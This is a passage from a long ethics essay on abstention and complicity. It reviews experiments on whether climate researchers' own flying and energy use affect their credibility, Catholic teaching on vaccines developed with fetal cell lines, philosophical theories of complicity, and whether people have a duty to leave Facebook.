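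People judge the same act more harshly when the person doing it has preached against it. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, gave 256 Americans stories about people such as Sofia, who drove her car every day. In one version, she had also told her coworkers how important it was to switch to bicycles. A second experiment, with 706 participants, used social media posts about politicians. The average acceptability rating of their conduct fell from 3.49 to 2.83 if they had spoken up for the climate. The penalty was smaller among supporters of climate policy, and for politicians on the participant's own side. Participants also divided $100 among three charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Reading about hypocrisy did not significantly change what they gave.

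### What a speaker's footprint does to an audience

Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published their first experiments on the question in 2016. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised an audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.55 if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that participants reacted more to home energy use than to flying, although flying contributes much more to a researcher's footprint. Many may have excused the flights as part of the job.

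Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, then tested whether the damage extends to support for the policies a researcher recommends. They recruited 3,646 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researcher in the story gave the same personal advice and also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When an audience member asked about the researcher's own energy use, he described either a modest, efficient home or a large house with high bills.

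His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the fall was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

The credibility scores partly measure inconsistency, because one of the six statements they are based on is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. Attari and colleagues also point out that only 4 of the 34 people who gave him very low scores supported a carbon tax, compared with 69 of the 81 who gave him very high ones. But people who already dislike carbon taxes probably distrust anyone who proposes one. The difference of 0.2 points is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned which house to read about. However, the researcher they read about tells others to save energy at home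 and doesn't do it himself, so the result may not apply to someone who campaigns for a carbon tax and gives no advice on how to live.

Campaigners who used to fly often can recover their credibility. In another experiment by the same team, 1,772 participants read about researchers who had changed their behavior to different degrees. A researcher who had cut down to two flights a year and one who had stopped flying both scored about as well as researchers with low footprints had in the earlier surveys.

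Sparkman and Attari also tested whether a campaigner can abstain too much. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who read about Katherine Branner, either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. Branner recommends a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10 per cent more than the standard one. In the least sustainable version, she has not signed up for the plan, eats a lot of meat and has made no effort to fly less. In the middle version she has signed up, eats less meat and avoids flying when she can. In the most sustainable version, she eats no meat or cheese and never flies. Participants rated how likely they would be to look into the plan, from 1 to 5:

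| Branner's way of life | As a scientist | As a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The scientist gained half a point by making some effort, and nothing more by giving up flying and meat completely. The neighbour's way of life mattered much less. The slight drop between the last two rows may be chance (p = 0.09 for both roles together), so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that audiences penalise people for behaving perfectly. It also can't isolate the effect of flying, because Branner's diet, home and electricity plan change at the same time. The unsustainable Branner recommends a plan she has not bought, which would put many people off even if she never flew.

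Similar evidence comes from a real campaign. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 towns in Connecticut. Volunteers who had installed panels through the scheme recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. The volunteers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic and better recruiters anyway.

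Resentment of conspicuous do-gooders is better documented for meat than for flying. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Julia Minson and Benoît Monin (2012) asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent offered something negative. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. Similarly, Sparkman and Attari write that patients who fear being judged may avoid doctors with very healthy lifestyles. A campaigner who abstains may therefore do better to talk about her own flying than her audience's.

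### Whether private action weakens support for laws

Garrison suspected abstainers of using their abstention as an excuse to do nothing more. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, that people who feel they have done their part at home become less willing to support laws. They call this effect crowding out, or negative spillover.

Seth Werfel, a political scientist, studied how saving energy affects support for a carbon tax in Japan, where people had joined a campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. About four years later, he surveyed 12,000 people and had half of them tick off what they had done to save energy. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that these people were about 13 per cent less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax. People in both groups had presumably saved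 electricity during the campaign, so the experiment shows the effect of being reminded of one's sacrifices rather than the effect of making them.

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest that personal and political solutions compete for people's limited attention. David Hagmann and George Loewenstein had reported related experiments in 2019. In one, 70 per cent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55 per cent did when they could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. A nudge about retirement savings did not reduce support for the tax. When the researchers explained how little the green nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered.

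Enrolling everyone in green electricity is a policy, not personal abstention, so these results apply only indirectly to a researcher who stops flying. They do suggest that if she presents her train journeys as a solution to climate change, her audience may see less need for a tax. She can reduce that risk by saying plainly how little one person's flights add to total emissions.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated Werfel's test in the United States and found a small effect that depended on the circumstances. In their first experiment, with 3,182 people, ticking off energy-saving habits reduced support for a carbon tax when participants were told that individuals would pay about $60 a month, but made no significant difference when they were told that industry would pay.

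Their second experiment, with 1,599 people, asked only about the tax on individuals. About 50 per cent of those who saw no checklist supported it, compared with 45 per cent of those who completed one, a gap that could be due to chance. Support was 57 per cent among participants who completed the checklist and then wrote about how their habits related to their values, their identity and their views on how people should live. The question about values asked for motives other than saving money, because many people in the first experiment had given that as their reason for saving energy, and it is also a reason to oppose the tax. Across both experiments, the checklist alone lowered support by about 0.12 standard deviations.

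Other studies have had mixed results. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does Personal Climate Change Mitigation Behavior Influence Collective Behavior* summarises three American surveys from 2021 and 2022. Reminding people of what they had already done to limit climate change made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, but no less willing to act collectively. Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, reports that a message about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in agriculture.

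In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed different mixtures of personal and government climate measures to 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and more than 600 other Australians. The mixture did not significantly affect support for government action in any of the three groups.

In the same year, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues tested lessons for Americans about which lifestyle changes cut emissions most (*Climate Action Literacy Interventions Increase Commitments to More Effective Mitigation Behaviors*). The lessons led people to commit to more effective changes. But Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports that when the lessons covered only personal behaviour, people became less likely to commit to voting or joining demonstrations over the climate.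 Goldwert and colleagues asked people to think about what they could do next, whereas Ghasemi's participants only rated how effective various measures were. This difference might explain the different results, although nobody has tested it directly.

Most of these experiments took a few minutes and tested the effect of a message. In *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, Lacasse (2017) recruited 125 volunteers through community organisations and randomly assigned some of them to take up a new environmental habit of their choice for three weeks. The new habit made them more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but had little direct effect on their support for climate policies. The study is small, but it comes closest to testing how abstaining affects the people who do it.

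### Combining abstention and advocacy

When the 2016 results came out, Attari said that climate researchers, including herself and her co-authors, "need to make strong efforts to reduce their own carbon footprints", according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). The later experiments support strong efforts more than total abstention. An expert who tells people to fly less will probably persuade more of them if she has cut down herself, but no evidence suggests that giving up her last two flights a year would help. She also has little reason to fear that cutting down will make her a worse campaigner. To avoid weakening support for laws, she should call for them in the same talk and explain that she wants them for the same reasons she flies less.

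Credibility gives a climate researcher a reason to abstain only to the extent that her audience cares whether she flies and is likely to find out. If credibility were all that mattered, she could take a secret holiday flight with a clear conscience. Hourdequin's argument from integrity still counts against that flight.

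## Vaccines developed with fetal cell lines: use combined with protest

The only rubella vaccine available to American doctors depends on cells from an aborted fetus, so parents who believe that abortion is a grave wrong may have no option between accepting it and leaving their children unvaccinated against rubella. The Catholic Church tells these parents that they may have their children vaccinated, as long as they also object to the way companies make the vaccine. The Church defends this position, which can look inconsistent to outsiders, with a detailed theory of how far a person may be involved in somebody else's wrongdoing.

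### How companies use the cells

Viruses multiply only inside living cells, so companies that make vaccines from weakened viruses need cells to grow them in. Some use cells from monkeys, rabbits or chicken embryos. Others use human cell lines, which are populations of cells that descend from a single tissue sample and keep dividing in the laboratory.

Two of these lines come from abortions in the 1960s, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005). Leonard Hayflick developed WI-38 in 1964 from the lungs of a fetus whose parents felt they had too many children. J. P. Jacobs developed MRC-5 two years later from a 14-week fetus whose mother had an abortion for psychiatric reasons. Companies have used these lines for vaccines against rubella, chickenpox, hepatitis A and rabies. Researchers also took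 the virus in the rubella vaccine from an infected aborted fetus.

The vaccines do not contain fetal cells. CIDRAP's *Catholic bishops tell Florida AG there's no theological reason for school vaccine exemptions* explains that purification removes them, and that the cell lines are still growing, so nobody needs tissue from another abortion. Some other products have only been tested on such cells. Scanlon's (2026) *Supreme Court declines Catholic woman's bid for religious exception to school vaccine policy* points out that researchers have tested common painkillers and antacids on HEK293, a line that began with a Dutch abortion in 1972.

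### Degrees of cooperation

Catholic theologians call complicity "cooperation in evil". They classify helpers by what they intend and by how closely their help is connected to the wrongdoing. Objectors to abortion, for example, regard it as the killing of a child. A nurse who helps a surgeon perform one because she wants it to succeed cooperates *formally*, which the theologians consider always wrong. A nurse who disapproves but helps in order to keep her job cooperates only *materially*.

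Material cooperation is *immediate* if the helper takes part in the wrongful act and *mediate* if she supplies something that makes it possible. The disapproving nurse's help is immediate. The Pontifical Academy for Life rules out immediate cooperation in any grave attack on human life, whatever the helper's reasons. The firm that sells the clinic its instruments cooperates mediately. Mediate cooperation can be near or remote, depending on how much time and how many steps separate the help from the wrongful act. The instrument firm's cooperation is nearer than that of the mine that supplied ore for the steel.

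Mediate cooperation is permissible if there is a proportionate reason, and a remote helper needs a less serious reason than a near one. Someone who works in the mine needs hardly any reason beyond earning a living.

People can also cooperate *passively*, by failing to denounce or prevent a wrong when they had a duty to do so. Passive cooperation matters most for vaccines, because it is hard to see how a parent in 2005 could have actively helped a surgeon in 1964. The Academy does describe the parent as cooperating in the abortion in a "very remote" way, but says that her passive cooperation stands out more. It also counts her as cooperating immediately in the marketing of the vaccine, which is still going on.

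### The Vatican's conditions

The Academy was replying to Debra Vinnedge, who ran a Florida group called Children of God for Life. She had asked whether parents could refuse these vaccines when schools required them. It answered that parents and doctors must use an alternative vaccine if there is one. If there isn't, they should do without, provided this causes no significant risk to their children or to the population. If the danger is considerable, they may use the vaccine "on a temporary basis". Meanwhile, they must use letters, associations and the media to press governments and companies for an alternative.

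Rubella shows why the Academy did not simply recommend refusal. The disease is usually mild in children but can kill or disable a fetus. The American epidemic of 1964 led to 2,100 newborn deaths and a combined 11,250 miscarriages and abortions. Concern for the unborn, which leads some people to object to the vaccine, is therefore also a reason to accept it. The Academy adds that parents who refuse it share responsibility if their child infects a pregnant woman and the virus harms her baby.

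The Vatican was stricter with scientists than with parents. Some ethics committees had accepted the use of fetal cells by researchers who obtained them from a supplier and had no connection with the abortion. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) rejected this position, arguing that a scientist contradicts himself if he condemns an injustice and then accepts the resulting material for his own work. It held that he must refuse the material, whereas parents may use a vaccine when their children's health is in danger, if they make their disagreement known. Like Hourdequin's argument about flying, this one appeals to integrity and does not depend on whether the scientist's refusal would prevent anything.

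A third ruling, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020), permits people to take a vaccine connected with these cell lines when no "ethically irreproachable" one is available. It classes their cooperation as passive, material and remote, and holds that the duty to avoid such cooperation lapses in the face of a grave danger. This permission presupposes that people who use the vaccines oppose abortion. Under the note, vaccination is not, as a rule, a moral obligation, but those who refuse it on grounds of conscience must do their utmost to avoid infecting others.

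If the parent would be at fault for keeping silent, it makes sense that speaking out would remove the fault. How much she has to do is less clear. The ethicist Jozef Zalot told Catholic News Agency that Catholics who took one of the Covid vaccines ought to tell the manufacturer that they object. Writing one letter takes little effort, but opposing these vaccines "by all means", as the Academy demands, would take most parents years.

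Protest of this kind also has little commercial force, because a company that knows objectors will take its vaccine anyway loses no sales by ignoring them. The Academy called its permission temporary, yet 15 years later *Moral Considerations Regarding the New COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020), from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), still described the only available rubella vaccine as dependent on fetal cell lines. A boycott might have put more pressure on the manufacturer, but it would have put children and pregnant women at risk, and the Academy said that the burden of the battle must not fall on them.

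### The bishops who said no

Five churchmen, including Cardinal Janis Pujats of Latvia and Bishop Joseph Strickland of Texas, rejected this reasoning in December 2020. In *On the moral illicitness of the use of vaccines made from cells*, published in Crisis Magazine, they argued that abortion is so monstrous that Catholics may not accept any "concatenation" with it, however remote. They wrote that anyone who takes such a vaccine benefits from the killing, and that the Church cannot bear convincing witness against abortion while its members take these vaccines.

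The dissenters accept the theory of material cooperation in other cases, including paying taxes and using the products of slave labour. This makes their objection to the vaccines harder to defend, because someone who buys slave-made goods today pays the slaveholder and gives him a reason to continue, whereas a parent who has her child vaccinated gives nobody a reason to have performed an abortion in 1964. If remoteness can excuse the buyer, it should also excuse the parent. The dissenters would answer that abortion is worse than slavery, but that would only mean the parent needs a stronger reason to cooperate, not that she contributed to the abortion.

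A ban on every link would also be difficult to follow consistently, because it would rule out the painkillers and antacids that researchers have tested on HEK293.

The argument about witness is better, because it does not require the parent to have contributed to anything. The experiments on climate researchers found that audiences do judge speakers by their conduct. However, the dissenters' only evidence about how people would react is that everyone they consulted disliked the idea of such vaccines. Refusing a vaccine that protects fetuses from rubella could also damage the Church's credibility.

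In *Never-Ending Story of the Use of Vaccines Derived from Aborted Infants* (2017), the moral theologian René Balák raises a different objection to the permissive view, that consequentialism has come to dominate the assessment of these vaccines. The Academy does weigh the risk of disease against the cooperation, but only after excluding formal cooperation and immediate cooperation in killing, which a consequentialist would weigh as well.

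Some bishops urged others to join their refusal, including Joseph Brennan of Fresno, who said in a video that he would not be able to take a vaccine developed with material from an aborted fetus and encouraged Catholics to do the same. The Jesuit magazine America (2020) reports that a memo from the US bishops' conference called the claim that any such connection makes vaccination immoral "an inaccurate portrayal of Catholic moral teaching".

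### Ranking the Covid vaccines

By March 2021 some Americans could choose between Covid vaccines, and the bishops' conference advised them to pick the one with the least connection to the cell lines. The table combines its two statements with a report by Catholic News Agency on the origin of PER.C6:

| Vaccine | Cell line | What the company used it for | The bishops' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and Moderna | HEK293, from an abortion in 1972 | A test to confirm that the vaccine worked | Choose one of these if possible |
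| AstraZeneca | HEK293 | Design, development, production and testing | Avoid if there is an alternative |
| Johnson & Johnson | PER.C6, from an abortion in 1985 | Design, development, production and testing | Choose Pfizer or Moderna instead if possible |

The USCCB's statement on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine (2021) limits its advice to choices among "equally safe and effective" vaccines. Several Catholic ethicists still thought the advice unwise. America's *Pastorally dangerous* (2021) quotes the theologian Lisa Fullam, who warned that deaths would continue unless people got vaccinated. Catholic Review reports that Bishop Kevin Rhoades, who had signed the statement, said in a video two days later that the most important thing was for people to get vaccinated.

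The ranking makes more sense as a measure of support for the continuing use of the cells than as a measure of cooperation in the abortions. Nobody vaccinated in 2021 contributed to the abortions, but demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine gave the company a reason to grow more PER.C6 cells. Demand for Pfizer's did not require anyone to repeat a finished test.

### Complicity as joining in

Secular philosophers have mostly developed their theories of complicity for other cases, such as war and shopping. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) discusses the airmen who firebombed Dresden in the Second World War. The city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown, but Kutz holds each accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part. On his theory, people act jointly when they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each does something meant to contribute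 to it. They need not want the goal, so an airman who opposes the raid and flies only to escape a dishonourable discharge still takes part.

The parent wants her child to be immune to rubella, and would be just as happy with a vaccine made using rabbit cells. She shares no goal with the surgeon who performed the abortion in 1964, so under Kutz's theory she is not complicit in it.

It also seems to clear ordinary shoppers of complicity. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines Carla, who sees a dress in a chain store called Big Box and finds out online that child slaves made it. David Schwartz argues that if she buys the dress, she joins in with the company, because making and selling clothes would be pointless without customers. Adrienne Martin argues that Carla instead joins the other customers, who together signal to the company that there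 is demand. Katz replies that Carla buys the dress because she wants to wear it, not to help Big Box profit or signal demand.

Katz is probably right about Carla's aims, but if so, Kutz's theory looks too lenient. Carla knows she is paying a company that profits from child slavery, and it is hardly an excuse that she was only thinking about the embroidery.

In other cases, the theory may be too harsh. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* describes Manu, who clears some picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. Suppose he kicks the picnickers' plates and spits in their salad. Some of Kutz's remarks imply that the players share accountability for what he does, though they didn't ask for his help and may not know about it.

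### Complicity as contributing

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as requiring a contribution to a wrong but no shared goal. A contributor's blame depends on four things: how bad the main wrong is, whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was doing, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They judge the size of her contribution by how close, reversible and frequent it was, how likely it was to be essential, whether she helped plan the wrong, and whether she and the wrongdoer responded to each other.

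Lawford-Smith applies these tests to people who buy clothes from sweatshops. Such buyers do not plan anything, and a single purchase is seldom essential. But they buy clothes again and again, and returning a T-shirt may not undo its effect on the shop's next order. Most of them dislike sweatshops, which reduces their blame without removing it. If one purchase in a hundred triggers a new order, a shopper who buys a hundred items can expect to have triggered one. (The chance that she has triggered at least one is about 63 per cent.)

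Budolfson objected that a purchase too small to affect production is also too small to support the producer. Katz answers that people can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. Suppose a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it. No single vote is necessary, but each belongs to a group of three that would be enough to pass the motion, and that would fall short without it. If ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, and ten rocks would have killed him, it would be odd to say that nobody contributed to his death.

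This is enough to make Carla complicit, but only slightly. Katz admits that Carla's contribution is tiny, and does not think it usually makes such a purchase wrong, all things considered.

Katz reports that Julia Driver also thinks people can participate in a wrong without making a difference to it, but only if the act is of a kind that *can* contribute. Someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind Big Box is not a participant, because taking rubbish doesn't bring the company any money.

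The parent resembles both Carla and the person at the dumpster. Nothing she does can contribute to the abortion, which is over, but her use of the vaccine may support the continuing use of the cells. If the objector regards that use as a second wrong, the theories give different answers about each:

| Theory | The parent and the abortion of 1964 | The parent and the continuing use of the cells | Carla and child slavery |
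|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Not complicit | Not complicit, if she only wants immunity | Not complicit, if she only wants the dress |
| Lepora and Goodin, as Katz reads them | Not complicit | Slightly complicit | Slightly complicit |
| Driver | Does not participate | Participates | Participates |
| Lawford-Smith | May overlook or condone it | Complicit if her use can be expected to add to it | Complicit, going by expected contribution |

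### Benefiting from a past wrong

Lawford-Smith's entry in the table's first column can be explained by her example of a friend who tells you about a racist remark he made on holiday. You cannot have contributed to the remark, but if you say nothing, you deliberately overlook it. She thinks many buyers do the same, because they know how a company treated its workers and carry on as if nothing had happened. She adds that if buyers criticised companies in other ways, their purchases would not necessarily signal that they were overlooking the wrongdoing.

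That gives the Vatican's position a secular defence, at least when the wrong is over. A parent who uses the vaccine and publicly objects to its origin is not overlooking the wrong. Protest is a weaker defence for someone who funds a continuing wrong. If Carla buys the dress and sends Big Box an angry letter, she has still given the company money.

Benefiting from a wrong may be objectionable even if nobody overlooks the wrong. Lawford-Smith cites Avia Pasternak's view that innocent beneficiaries of an injustice should give up what they gained from it. Those who seek out the benefit, or could have avoided it at reasonable cost, may owe the victims more than they gained. Neither duty fits vaccination well, because the parent cannot give back her child's immunity and, on the objector's premise, the victim is dead. Campaigning on behalf of other fetuses may be the closest she can come to compensation.

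Most people do not think that benefiting from a wrong is always wrong. If a murdered man's kidney saves a stranger's life, the stranger has done nothing wrong. But it would be different if murderers had begun to count on hospitals' demand for kidneys. Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about a thief who would not have stolen a painting without a dealer ready to sell it. Accepting the benefits of a wrong contributes to wrongdoing when wrongdoers can expect people to accept them. This is also a reason to worry about using AI models whose developers took their training data without consent.

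The recorded reasons for the abortions from which WI-38 and MRC-5 were derived had nothing to do with vaccines, so there is no sign that anyone was counting on future patients. The existing lines don't need new tissue, but researchers have created new lines since the 1960s, including HEK293 and PER.C6. An objector could reasonably fear that wide acceptance of products made with fetal cell lines makes another line more likely, although the expected effect of vaccinating one child must be tiny.

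The USCCB worries more that people who benefit from these vaccines may grow complacent about abortion, and that others may infer from their behaviour that abortion cannot be so bad. The bishops offer no evidence for this, and a vaccine could have the opposite effect by reminding people of its origin. But the concern would explain why the bishops want Catholics to keep objecting even when a letter is unlikely to change how a company makes its vaccines.

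### When there is an alternative

An alternative vaccine changes what a parent gives up by refusing the one made with fetal cells, and so removes her reason for cooperating, even though it brings her no closer to the abortion. In 2005 Japanese companies were making rubella vaccines with cells from rabbits and quail, while American parents had only the one that depended on WI-38. Under the Academy's rules, a mother in Osaka had to choose one of the Japanese vaccines, while a mother in Ohio with the same convictions could use the WI-38 vaccine. This is consistent with universalizability because their circumstances differed in a relevant way.

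An alternative may exist but still be out of reach. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith treats an alternative vaccine as unavailable if it is too difficult to store and transport, or if the health authorities do not let patients choose. Lawford-Smith likewise excuses a shopper who is too poor to buy anything but sweatshop clothes, but not one who could easily order other clothes online. She argues that people have no duty to avoid complicity when avoiding it altogether is impossible or too demanding. They then have only the duties that follow from being complicit, such as helping the workers.

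People who refuse a vaccine put others at risk as well as themselves. Unlike the families who gave up sugar in 1791 and drank their tea unsweetened, a family that refuses the rubella vaccine endangers pregnant strangers. The case for using the vaccine is therefore stronger than the case for buying almost any other product with an objectionable history. The risk to others also affects whether institutions may require vaccination, even if refusing it is permissible.

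Parents who refuse, out of conviction, a vaccine that a school or state has the authority to require are conscientious objectors. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, told the state's Catholic bishops that their schools had to accept religious exemptions, partly because of the fetal cell lines. The bishops refused, according to CIDRAP, citing the Church's teaching that people must look after their health, taking into account the needs of others.

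The bishops' policy can be reconciled with the Vatican's statement that vaccination must be voluntary. The same document requires people who refuse vaccines to protect others from infection, and an unvaccinated child in a crowded classroom may be unable to do that. A school can exclude the child for this reason without claiming that the parents' objection is sinful. Catholic Culture's *US dioceses vary in granting, denying religious exemptions to vaccines* reports that Catholic schools' policies differ from diocese to diocese.

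In September 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Catholic mother in New York who wanted to send her son to kindergarten unvaccinated. Scanlon reports that she believed vaccination would mix his blood with "the remains of aborted human beings". This is false. If her objection rests on that belief, she needs accurate information about vaccines before a theory of complicity.

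## Leaving Facebook: when abstaining depends on what others do

What a person loses by leaving a social network depends on who still uses it, whereas a shopper can give up chicken without much caring whether the neighbours do too.

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had harvested the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Many people left Facebook and urged others to follow, using the hashtag #DeleteFacebook. The United Nations also blamed Facebook for the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Later that year the New York Times revealed that Facebook had hired a firm that tried to discredit its critics by linking them to the financier George Soros.

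### Moral red lines

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao had used Facebook since 2008 and had mostly benefited from it. In a November 2018 article for the New York Times, which Gulf News also published, he asked whether he now had a duty to leave. He thought that people who deliberately spread hate speech or fake news certainly did. The harder case was people who mostly share photos of their cats, and he gave three reasons why Facebook's wrongs concern them too:

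- Their presence encourages their friends to stay, and some of those friends may spread the harmful material.
- Their data may help Facebook refine its algorithms even if it never experiments on them, much as a drug trial needs a control group that never receives the drug.
- Staying may be like not paying taxes. A few missing payments hardly affect the budget, but the people who withhold them fail to take part in something that achieves a good end.

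Liao nevertheless decided to stay. He thought that ordinary users need not leave unless the company crosses a "moral red line", in which case, he wrote, "we will all have an obligation to opt out". Facebook would have crossed one if it had sold data to Cambridge Analytica knowing that the firm would use it to subvert an election, or if it had intentionally helped to spread hate speech in Myanmar. Liao thought the evidence showed that Facebook had intended neither.

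It is unclear why the company's intentions should matter so much. Simpson, in *The Ethics of Quitting Social Media*, objects that a user who contributes slightly to a bad result is not excused just because neither she nor Facebook's directors intended it. The same defence would excuse people who live carbon-intensive lives or buy goods made by indentured workers.

Ted Lechterman makes a related criticism in *The Ethics of #DeleteFacebook*, published on the Blog of the APA. Some harms, such as echo chambers, may come with any social network, however responsible its executives are, so a test based only on deliberate wickedness is too narrow. He also denies that people who are complicit must always withdraw. Almost all petrol and plastic indirectly supports the Saudi government, and with it the war in Yemen, but few of us conclude that we must stop using oil. We might instead send aid to Yemen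 or press for sanctions. Similarly, people who stay on Facebook may be better able to monitor and contest its policies.

They do have to contest them, though, which may be harder than it sounds. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which some users post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. When they all do this on a heated topic, their real opinion disappears from the platform, and they end up worse off than if they had all been honest.

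Simpson concludes that leaving Facebook is permissible and can be useful, but that "we are not obliged to Quit", a milder position than his criticism of Liao might suggest. He thinks the main problems are for "Power Players" (executives, lawmakers and regulators) to solve, and that ordinary users are mostly the victims. A user may have some reason to leave, but she can't tell whether leaving would improve anything. Simpson compares leaving Facebook to protect democracy with buying organic fruit to save bees, which may help very slightly or not at all.

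This is a form of the inefficacy objection, and uncertainty alone does not support it. The man who bought a chicken every Saturday could not tell whether any particular purchase mattered either, but the expected effect of each one was probably close to one bird. Simpson could reply that economists have data on chicken, whereas it is much harder to trace how closing one account would make democracy healthier.

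### How one departure affects the next

Yet Simpson also explains why leaving might do more than this comparison with fruit implies. Social media has network effects, meaning that a platform becomes more useful, or harder to leave, as more people use it. Using it is also partly a convention, a regular practice that people follow mainly because others do. A choir announces its concerts on Facebook because its singers are there, and some of them are there only because of those announcements. If enough singers left, the choir would send emails instead, and people without accounts would no longer miss concerts.

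Leaving therefore has an effect that giving up sugar lacks. Other buyers took up part of the sugar that a family refused, but when a singer leaves Facebook, her friends have slightly less reason to open it. Suppose that every five departures lead, on average, to one more. Each departure then removes 1.25 people in total:

1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

The corresponding figure for chicken was 0.76. The one-fifth is only an illustration. For someone with few friends on the platform, the true number will be close to zero.

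Conventions can also collapse suddenly. Simpson cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who says that a few conspicuous non-conformists are sometimes enough to cause this. Imagine ten friends who keep in touch through Facebook. Anna will leave whatever the others do, Ben will leave once one person has gone, Chloe once two have gone, and so on up to the tenth friend, who is waiting for nine. When Anna leaves, the others follow one by one. But if Ben waits for two people to go first, nobody follows Anna.

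Anna probably doesn't know which group she is in, so, like Kagan's chicken buyer, she has to decide by the expected effect of leaving. If she thinks there is a 1 in 9 chance that all nine of the others will follow her, and that otherwise none will, the expected number of further departures is one.

The journalist Josie Cox dismissed #DeleteFacebook because Facebook had more than two billion users and was gaining new ones daily, particularly in Asia and Africa. Facebook's size and growth are a good reason to doubt that the campaign could have destroyed the company, but they matter less to Anna's friends, who use Facebook to talk to each other.

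### A duty to quit

Campbell (2024), in *Not just a tool*, argues that we have a duty to leave social media. He says Facebook is unlike a hammer because a hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up. Developers build social media to hold people's attention, using nudges, features that make a choice more likely without forcing it. For example, Facebook changed its notification signal from blue to red after finding that red was more effective, and YouTube loads another video when the last one ends.

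Campbell's case rests partly on what people owe themselves. He cites studies that link heavy use to poor mental health, and a randomised trial in which people assigned to light use improved. This evidence supports cutting down more directly than leaving. He replies that nudges make light use hard to keep up, and compares light use to smoking an occasional cigarette. Someone who has spent ten minutes a day on Facebook for ten years could reasonably object that she has kept her use light.

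The rest of Campbell's case concerns future users. Developers learn which nudges work by trying them on current users, who are something like test subjects for designs that will keep later users on the platform longer. Campbell thinks we should deprive developers of these subjects. But an experiment on two billion people will give the same result if one of them leaves. To show that each person has a duty to leave, he needs to answer this inefficacy objection, for example with Nefsky's claim that people can help without making a difference.

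He argues more convincingly that leaving makes other people less reliant on social media. He adds that the conventions become more entrenched every year, so leaving keeps getting harder. If he is right, people who are going to leave together should do so soon. It is less clear what this implies for somebody whose friends will all stay, since she would face the full difficulty of leaving and might not make it any easier for them.

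### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much of a platform's hold on people comes from other people's use of it. In the summer of 2023 they recruited more than 1,000 American college students for online experiments. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on closing their accounts for four weeks under three conditions:

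1. Everybody else carries on as usual.
2. The researchers have also asked all the other participating students at the university to close their accounts in return for money.
3. All the participating students, including the person answering, close their accounts together.

Under the third condition, students could say either how much they would need to be paid to accept it or how much they would pay to make it happen.

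To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer. A selected student who had asked for less than the offer would receive the full offer and close the account, while one who had asked for more would keep the account and get nothing. Students therefore could not increase the payment by asking for a higher amount, but they could lose the deal. The researchers said they would carry out one of the campus-wide closures only if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

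These are the average answers from people who used each platform:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after the others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. A person in the trap chooses to use the product, given that others do, but would be better off if nobody used it. The prices make it possible to work out what the average TikTok user fears. Give a campus without TikTok a value of zero. A campus where everyone uses it, including him, is then worth −$24 to him. He would need $55 to leave alone, so being the one person without it must be worth $55 less than that:

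−$24 − $55 = −$79

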